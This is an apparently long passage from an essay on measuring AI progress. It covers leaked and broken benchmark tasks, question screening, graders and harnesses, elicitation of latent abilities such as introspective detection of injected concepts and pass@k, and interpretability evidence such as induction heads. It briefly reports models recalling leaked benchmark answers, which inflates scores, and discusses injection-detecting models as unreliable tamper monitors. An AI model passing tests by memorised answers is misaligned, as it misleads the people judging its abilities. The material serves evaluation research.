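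Some models had been exposed to the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included the fact that a later release of the software had added the parameter the tests required. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of certain tasks. Thirty-one problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the leading score had risen in six months, although OpenAI doesn't show that leaks produced that gain.

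Leaked test questions probably favour newer models, because the questions had more time to end up in their training text. But old scores may be inflated too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that the test may have been in its training data.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

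Meanwhile the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and correcting for them requires checking every task individually.

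In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, the figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of an original 350. Scores rose across the board and the ranking stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. The errors therefore had little effect on how models ranked, but they distort the gain calculated by subtracting an old model's score on the first version from a new model's score on the second.

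### Questions chosen because the old models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 expert questions on subjects from classics to quantum mechanics. To keep the test hard, the researchers required contributors to try each question first on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more versions of o1 if the question had no image. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers.

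These are the scores on the finished test:

| Model | Used to screen questions? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | no | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design". The screening models still score above zero because their answers vary. A model that gets a question right one time in three has a two-in-three chance of failing it at the screening and so letting it through.

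Screening out questions that an old model solves can make an equally good new model look better. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions and each model can solve 300, with 200 in common. The organisers remove the 300 that the old model solves. Of the 700 left, the old model solves none and the new one solves 100, a lead of about 14 percentage points.

Screening can't fully explain the scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Grok 2 wasn't used to screen the questions and still scored only 3.0%, so they were hard for that generation of models (though models trained on similar text also tend to fail on similar questions). Later models have improved far more than screening alone could plausibly explain. But the early scores are artificially low, and nobody knows by how much, because nobody tested the 2024 models on a comparable set of unscreened questions.

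*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect more cleanly. The experiment took four existing tests, removed the questions that were easy for a given model, and repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. Stronger filters lowered every model's scores. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored 80% to 90%, but after the strongest filtering none scored above 45%. Scores fell most for models built on the same network as the filter, and the ranking of models depended on which model was the filter.

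The filtered sets also contained an unusually large share of questions on which human annotators disagreed. That is what one would expect, because a question with a wrong official answer stumps every good model. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts for Humanity's Last Exam involved a wrong answer key, and that the models "failed" all of those. They would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that got through. (This treats each attempt as a separate question, which is probably not quite right.)

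Reviewers could not be relied on to catch wrong answers, since they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of auditing, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts dispute 15.4% of the public questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research company FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading. Phan and colleagues then had several experts recheck questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

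Removing the bad questions afterwards can bias scores in the other direction. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited the exam's physics questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. To save time, they checked only questions that Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. The corrected set keeps 116 of the 202 questions. If Sol had scored nothing on the other 86, dropping them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. Dropping them is fair if they really were faulty, but a faulty question that Sol happened to get "right" would have stayed in.

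Other researchers use only part of Humanity's Last Exam. *FUSE* (2026) uses 649 of the exam's 2,500 questions and leaves out any that no model response answered correctly. The resulting single-attempt score of 52.1% isn't comparable with a score on the full exam, though both carry the exam's name.

### Graders

Even when the questions stay the same, the method for deciding whether an answer matches the official one may change. For Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o graded answers during the screening, and o3-mini graded them for the published scores. *XYEval* (2026) instead checks for an exact match and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash if there isn't one. These three methods could easily disagree about a rounded number or an answer in unusual notation. If later graders are better at recognising correct answers, scores will rise over time even if the answers don't improve.

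A rigid program can be worse than a model. On PHYBench, a set of physics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the official answer was √6P/18. These are the same quantity, but the benchmark's grading program gave Sol no credit. Ansari and colleagues regraded a sample of 100 problems with a language model and removed 13 faulty ones:

| Model | Original score | After regrading and removals |
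|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

Sol went from 20 points behind Gemini to level with it. The original scores made Sol look much worse at physics, but the main difference was in how it wrote its formulas.

Scores on CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, show how much the whole evaluation set-up can change a result. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported 32.3% for Sol on 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues got 82.6% for the same model at the same reasoning effort, before repairing any questions. They used only 56 of the challenges, but Sol would still have scored about 66% on the full 70 if it had failed the other 14. The rest of the gap must come from the evaluation itself. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers and worked out their own, so both the answer key and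 the grader differed, and they can't say how much each contributed.

### Separating the model from the harness

Developers also give new models more to work with. Epoch AI's FrontierMath harness lets a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens on one problem. Giving an old model the same allowance wouldn't make the test equal. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, could take in only 128,000 tokens at a time. The company that made the model often chooses the harness. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) observes that most scores for leading models come from their developers, and that independent checks follow weeks or months later. As described earlier, a change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 30 points.

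Testers can separate the two influences by running each model in each harness. Here is an invented result:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| New model | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Gain from the model | 30 points | 35 points | |

A company that publishes the new model's 80% next to the old model's 20% reports a gain of 60 points. With both models in the new harness, the difference is 35 points. The other 25 come from the harness, which would raise the old model's score from 20% to 45%.

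If the new model replaces the old one before the harness changes, each change contributes 30 of the 60 points. The split depends on the order because the new model gains slightly more from the new harness than the old model does. For someone choosing a model with today's tools, the relevant figure is the 35 points that the new model contributes when the harness changes first.

These figures should be reported with confidence intervals. On a test of 200 questions, with the four scores treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 35-point gain runs from about 26 to 44 points. The evidence that the new model uses the harness better is far weaker. That difference is 5 points, with an interval from about −8 to 18, and distinguishing it from zero would take about 1,250 questions. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one would usually narrow the intervals.

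### A fair comparison and what it costs

For a fair comparison, testers have to announce the tests, harnesses, grader and measure of gain before they see the new model, so that nobody can pick the benchmark on which it happened to do well. This takes almost no effort, but a test chosen that early may turn out to be far too easy or too hard. Testers would therefore need several tests of different difficulty, and the extra ones may be wasted.

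The questions should be new and private, and the testers shouldn't screen them against either model. Good questions are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam had a prize fund of $500,000, or $200 for each question in the final set, and many of its answers were still disputed. Checking questions also takes a lot of work. An automated filter flagged 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, so the flagged tasks alone took 1,430 reviews. Reviewers should also check a sample of the questions that models passed.

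Private questions don't stay private for long, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers. Unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions, the testers may need new ones for the next comparison. Funding can also compromise secrecy. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Both models should then attempt every question in both harnesses, with the same limits on computation. A given limit may suit one model better, so it is worth trying several. One grader should mark all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. With three limits, 500 questions and five attempts per question, the four combinations of model and harness require 30,000 attempts. Someone also has to keep the old harness working.

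Repeated attempts don't make up for having too few questions. Sarkar ranked eight models on at most 22 prompts each, then repeatedly resampled those prompts to see whether the ranking held. The bottom model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the top model stayed first in only 68%, and each of the middle four kept its place in 27% to 48%.

When the old model is no longer available, testers can do only part of this. If someone saved its answers, testers can regrade them with a new grader and leave out the faulty questions, much as Schaeffer and colleagues did with LaMDA's published outputs. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish its verdicts on individual CritPt challenges, so outsiders can't correct its scores this way. Testers can also run the new model in the old harness, if the software and questions survive. In the example above, that would give them the 30-point gain.

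They would still lack the old model's 45% in the new harness. Testing an open model of about the same age in both harnesses could indicate how much the new harness would have helped, but the two models might not benefit equally. Unless OpenAI restores access to GPT-3, nobody outside the company can test it with new questions, better prompts or more attempts, and its published scores alone can't show whether it had abilities that the original tests missed.

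## Did earlier models lack the ability, or did the tests miss it?

A model can fail a test of an ability it has. The prompt may not make the task clear, or post-training may have taught the model to decline such requests. If a model succeeds at a task one time in fifty, a test with one attempt per question will usually miss the ability.

Testers try to rule out these explanations through elicitation, which means using better prompts, more attempts, tools or a little extra training. Researchers first credited recent models with the abilities to report on their own internal states and solve hard mathematics problems, but elicitation has made it less clear that these abilities are new.

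### Can Claude notice a planted concept?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) tested whether Claude models notice changes to their own activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations while the model was reading and answering something else. He told the model that such injections were possible before asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

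He sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The first is accuracy, which requires the model's description of its state to be true. The second is grounding, which requires the description to depend on the state, so that it would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating a phrase from training. The third is internality, which requires the state to influence the description inside the network. A model that sees it has written "bread" six times and infers an injection doesn't meet this criterion.

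The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. The network must register that it is in a certain state before reporting it. When asked what it is thinking about, a model may complete "I am thinking about" with "bread" only because the injection made that word likely. Lindsey had no direct test for this, but his yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence, because there is no obvious reason why a pattern for bread would make "yes" more likely.

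A model succeeded if it answered coherently, said there was an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time across 50 concepts.

Several controls support the result. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Random patterns had to be much stronger than concept patterns before it noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. To test whether the model might be claiming detections just to talk about the concept, Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

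### Older Claude models

Lindsey tested nine released models, going back to the Claude 3 family. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded more often than the older models, which looks like an ability emerging in the newest and most capable models. But among the other seven, success didn't rise clearly with capability, and some of the older models were reluctant to take part.

Anthropic also had unreleased variants of these models, built on the same base models but post-trained to avoid refusing requests. Some variants of older models did better than the released versions. Others claimed to detect injections when there were none, so answering "yes" more often did not by itself show better detection. But the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 detected real injections significantly more often than they raised false alarms. The low scores of the released versions therefore partly reflect post-training,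 though the variants' training may have added some ability as well as removing reluctance to answer.

On an easier task, all nine models did far better than chance. Lindsey injected a concept into each model while it read an unrelated sentence. In separate trials, he asked it to name the word it was thinking about and to copy out the sentence. Even the older models could often do both. He doesn't find this very surprising, since networks hold abstract information in their middle layers, but it shows that whether earlier models can introspect depends on the task.

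### A hidden signal in a 2024 model

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for the ability in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024. They injected a concept while the model processed an opening exchange whose wording they had fixed in advance. Then they stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The model had written none of the exchange, so it couldn't infer the injection from anything odd in its own output. It could rely only on the stored results of processing the earlier text.

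The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word instead of collecting answers. With a plain prompt, it was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so an ordinary test using that prompt would have found nothing. Then they added a document that explained how information from earlier text stays available inside a network and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

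They also read the network's prediction at each layer, as if that layer were the last. With an injection, the probability of "yes" started to rise around layer 48 of 64 and came close to 100% around layer 60. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, so something late in the network suppressed the answer.

An injection might simply make a model less sure of everything, so the researchers asked control questions too:

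| Type of question | Example | Largest change in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | under 0.2 points |
| Matter of opinion | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Common misconception | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |
| Introspection | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 points |

The clear questions rule out a general push towards "yes". The results on misconceptions are more worrying, because with some prompts those answers shifted more than the answers to the introspection question. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model being unsure what to answer.

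The explanation of the mechanism also mattered less than the headline result suggests. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 70% with the accurate explanation and 84% when the researchers kept the document but falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights. It was also 84% when they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless filler text. A model could answer the vague question just because the concept was still active, without noticing the injection.

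Two larger models gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-72B scored even higher with the accurate explanation, at 88.6%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.2% without the document and 37.9% with it, which is worse than guessing. A prompt that brings out an ability in one model can hide it in another, so giving both models the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

The form of the question also matters. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to say "yes" when asked if it detected a thought, but raised its chance of saying "yes" by the same amount when asked if the Moon is made of green cheese. By this test, the model could not introspect. Yet when asked which of five sentences had a concept injected into it, the same model was right about 88% of the time at its best setting, compared with 20% for guessing.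 A yes-or-no test can therefore miss a real ability or falsely indicate one.

### How models detect an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) offers an explanation for the suppressed answers. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found "gate" features, which are patterns of activity that promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates features earlier in the network that weaken the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the strongest gates to their normal state during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

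They then removed the pattern of activity that drives the model to refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Post-training therefore seems to suppress the ability, as Lindsey's results from older models suggested.

But post-training also seems to create the ability to detect injections. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether there was one or not, and its gates were much weaker than the assistant version's. OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, could tell the difference only after preference tuning. The ability can therefore fairly be called latent in the assistant model, but on this evidence the base model lacked it.

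In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided free-form answers by injecting a concept at one of ten positions and asking the model which one. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. They also found two small sets of attention heads, one that affects whether the model reports a change and another that affects which position it names. When they fed the two sets activity from injections at different positions, the model usually named the position that matched the second set's activity.

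### Do models know what changed?

Lindsey required a model to name the injected concept, but noticing an injection and naming the concept may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at the best layer, but it did not name the right concept more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the concept, such as "toast" for bread.

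On control questions, at one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked about injections into itself, so the effect is probably real, but the raw rate of "yes" answers overstates it.

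Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seem to contradict the finding about content. They injected one of nine concepts into the model and could often work out which one from the option it preferred on a numbered list. With the best prompt, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. The preferred option was correct 99.9% of the time for programming but never for cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such a test shows only that the injected concept still affects the model, not that the model recognises it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

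*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether the models detect injections specifically. Besides ordinary and injected trials, the researchers ran some in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B passed Lindsey's original test, but it often reported these prompts as injections too. Even when it was given a separate answer for manipulated prompts, it did little better than chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model may just be responding to anything unusual.

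Zou and colleagues would still count detecting an unusual state as introspection, provided that the report depends on the state and isn't a direct translation of it into words. This part of the disagreement is about definitions, so better scores won't settle it. Under either definition, though, the case that the ability first appeared in Claude Opus 4 is weak. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, passed the original test, and Singh and colleagues note that its score, taken at face value, would make it substantially more introspective than Claude. They had no access to the Claude models, so nobody knows whether Opus 4.1 would pass the harder test.

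### A hundred attempts at one problem

For mathematics and programming, testers can look for a hidden ability by letting a model try again. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model that is right in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2%. Its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

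Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare several models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the training behind reasoning models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before the training than after it.

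An invented test with two problems shows how the curves can cross:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After training, the model is far more useful on problem A but no longer solves problem B. Yue and colleagues think that, in practice, reward training similarly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce and narrows the range of problems the model can solve. As further evidence, they report that the trained models' solutions were already reasonably probable under the base models.

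Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely got right. They found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. They also found the same crossing on programming problems, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test.

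### Can reward training add solutions?

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the usual method struggles with the hardest problems. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0. The training then strengthens or weakens an attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

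If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so the model learns to favour the successful solution. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

This also suggests how longer training could help. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, one group of eight attempts would almost certainly fail, but 1,000 such groups would have a 55% chance of including at least one success for training to reinforce. Learning from easier problems might also raise the odds during training. Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve.

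Whether such a solution would be new depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. If the base model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, a test with 256 attempts would miss this about 97% of the time, and a later success would look like a new ability. With unlimited attempts, no solution would count as new, because even a model that picks words at random would eventually write it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

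In June 2026, Cai and colleagues reported a gain in pass@k at large k. They measured how many attempts a model needed for each problem. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then used ordinary reward training. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points compared with the base models. Reward training without a teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

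That result rebuts the claim that reward training can't help a model solve new problems, but it contradicts Yue and colleagues less than the paper's title implies. They had already found that a model can learn new solutions from a stronger teacher, and reward training alone again added none. Two of the three test sets were AIME exams with 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises a score by more than three percentage points. It remains plausible that reward training alone can add solutions given enough time, but these experiments don't test that.

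### Light fine-tuning as a test

If a model shows an ability only after a little training, it may have had the ability all along, or the training may have taught it. Hahami and colleagues trained models to say which of ten sentences contained an injected concept. The smallest model, a Llama with 1 billion weights, improved its score from 9.6% to 60.6%, where guessing would score 10%. The researchers describe this both as training the ability and as unlocking it.

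Training seems more likely to have taught the smallest model a new ability than to have revealed one it already had. These scores are averages over many layers and injection strengths, but even at its best setting the model reached only 15.4% before training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's average rose less, from 16.8% to 28.3%, but before training it was already right every time at its best setting, so training extended an existing ability to more conditions.

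Hahami and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the average is weak evidence of a general skill. At the best settings, however, the trained model was right every time.

The less new ability a change can add, the better it works as a test for latent ability. Macar and colleagues left Gemma's existing weights alone and trained a single set of numbers, which they added to its activations on every prompt. On 100 concepts that weren't in the training examples, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. A fixed addition can do little to create a new procedure, and the layers that mattered for detection stayed much the same. This is good evidence that the model already had most of the machinery.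 The 39.9% that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got by rewriting the prompt is also fairly strong evidence, because a new prompt changes no weights.

Fine-tuning needs controls too. Testers should use new cases, as Macar and colleagues did, and report how performance rises with the number of training examples. An ability that appears after 20 examples is more likely to have been latent than one that needs 20,000. Giving the same training to a model that almost certainly lacks the ability would show how much a model can learn from the examples alone. When testers compare generations, they should also put equal effort into each model, just as they should use the same harness. If they fine-tune only the new model, they can't conclude that the old one lacked the ability.

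### Absent, latent, unreliable, reliable

"Can do it" and "can't do it" are too coarse for these results. Four terms describe them better:

| Term | What testers find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No success beyond guessing, despite serious elicitation | Detecting injections, in Gemma's base model, as far as anyone has tested |
| Latent | Failure under ordinary prompting, success after elicitation | Detecting injections, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
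| Unreliable | Some success under ordinary prompting | Detecting and naming injected concepts, in Claude Opus 4.1, at about 20% |
| Reliable | Success nearly every time, on new cases and with reworded prompts | None of the introspection results so far |

"Absent" means only that testers haven't found the ability so far, so the term should come with a description of what they tried. The number of attempts can make the other terms more precise. Cai and colleagues, for instance, group problems by whether a model solves them right away, within 8, 32 or 256 attempts, or not at all in 256. What counts as reliable depends on the use. Failing one time in ten is acceptable for a tool that suggests report titles but not for one that sets drug doses.

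Making an unreliable ability reliable can matter as much in practice as adding a new one. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check each attempt at a problem. At a 2% success rate, finding a correct answer takes 50 attempts on average, or more than eight hours of checking. At 90%, it takes about 11 minutes. The base model, at 2%, could already solve the problem, but few people would have used it for that.

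Even a low false alarm rate can make a model a poor monitor when tampering is rare. Suppose a model detected 39.9% of injections and raised a false alarm in 0.8% of normal conversations. If someone tampered with one conversation in 1,000, only about one alarm in 21 would be genuine.

When a computer can check the answers, a low success rate may be enough. An attacker trying to break into a computer system can run 100 attempts automatically and needs only one to work, so a 2% success rate is already dangerous. Someone testing a model for such risks should look at pass@100, while a hospital that wants summaries of patient records should look at pass@1.

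## What would show that a new internal structure has emerged?

Elicitation can show that an older model already had an ability, but it doesn't reveal how the older or newer model arrives at its answers. A newer model that adds long numbers more reliably may have a new procedure for carrying digits, or it may use the old one with fewer errors. Telling these apart requires looking inside the network, and some kinds of internal evidence are much stronger than others.

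### A ladder of evidence

The table uses carrying digits as its example. In large models, each finding tends to be harder to establish than the one above it.

| | Finding | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe can tell from the network's activity whether a digit has to be carried | The network lacks the information | The network ignores it |
| Used | Changing that activity changes the answer as predicted | The information is an idle by-product | The network normally relies on something else |
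| Needed | Removing the structure ruins addition and spares other skills | It plays a minor part, or any damage would do the same harm | It existed long before the ability |
| Timed | During training, the structure forms when the ability appears | An old structure is getting credit for a new ability | Some other change caused both |
| New | The same method finds it in the newer model and not in the older one | The older model had it too | The older model does the job in another way |

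Probes give the weakest evidence because a powerful probe can compute the feature it is supposed to find in the network. For example, a network's activity contains the digits being added, and a probe with enough capacity could learn to calculate the carry from them. Using simple probes reduces this risk, as does testing the same probe on a network with random weights. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with its target. The probes that seemed to detect contradictions in short stories, for example, may have detected surprising sentences instead.

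Editing an internal structure gives evidence that the model uses it only if the model's behaviour changes as predicted. For example, when the model adds 27 and 35, erasing the carry should change its answer from 62 to 52. If the model answers with an unrelated word, the edit has only broken the model.

Testing a structure by removing it requires two comparisons. Removing the same number of randomly chosen parts shows whether any damage of that size would impair the skill, and testing unrelated skills shows whether the harm is specific. A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret, since other parts of the network may compensate.

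Even if a structure forms just as scores rise, we still need evidence that it contributes to the model's performance. Many things change inside a network during training, and some will coincide with a rise in scores by accident.

A structure could pass all five tests and still not count as emergent by Krakauer and colleagues' standard. A network that stored all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers would have a structure that is readable, used, needed and possibly new, but that structure would only be more memory. A carrying procedure is a simpler organisation because it needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for combining them, and it also works for longer numbers.

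Their five conditions concern this difference, and they think the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes abruptly to such an organisation.
- Compression: the system itself works with a compact representation.
- Novel bases: it builds what it represents from a small internal "alphabet".
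- Generalisation: abilities gained on one task carry over to others.

Krakauer and colleagues apply these conditions strictly to language models because training adjusts every weight towards good predictions. Nobody designed or trained the atoms in quartz to make it piezoelectric, but a trained system's skill may be just what the training put there, so they hold that outward behaviour alone can't establish emergence in such a system.

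They also reject double descent, a pattern in which some networks' error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the networks grow. Ordinary regression can produce the same curve, so the curve doesn't show that a new internal structure has emerged. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive, in which the statistical pattern of an image network's learned features changes qualitatively where the error peaks.

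### Induction heads

The best-studied candidate for a structure behind in-context learning is the induction head, a type of attention head that continues repeated text. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley". When "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". The general rule is

A B … A → B.

It takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one records, at each token, which token came just before it. At the second A, the induction head uses this record to attend to the token that came just after the first A, which is B, and makes B a more likely prediction. The rule works for any A and B, even in a random sequence the model has never seen. One short rule thus replaces a long list of word pairs, which fits the compression condition well.

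Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed these heads through the training of 34 models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

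Induction heads formed in the same window. Single-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in this way, formed none and never improved much. The models with induction heads also began to make the mistakes one would expect of a copying rule. For example, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that a single head could use both a token and the one before it. One-layer models now improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) again found, in a small network, that loss fell suddenly as induction circuits formed.

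For small models, then, there is good evidence that in-context learning depends on induction heads and improves when they form. Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for their largest models and call the evidence there correlational. They also raise a possible common cause, which is that the models may have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, making induction heads possible along with much else.

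Their measure was about 0.4 for models of many sizes, which suggests that induction heads can't explain why larger models learn better from prompts than smaller ones. But the measure is the difference between the 50th token and a later one, so a model that improves equally at both gets better overall without changing it.

### Few-shot learning in larger models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested a rival explanation on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Function vector heads carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "name the capital". To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

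Removing induction heads lowered accuracy on few-shot tasks. But heads that scored high as induction heads also tended to score high as function vector heads, so some of the removed heads were doing both jobs. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

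Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises because the two groups explained different abilities and called both "learning". On the older measure, which is the difference in loss between two positions, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smaller models.

Function vector heads also formed later in training, at around step 16,000 of 143,000, compared with step 1,000 for induction heads. Many began as induction heads, but no function vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism.

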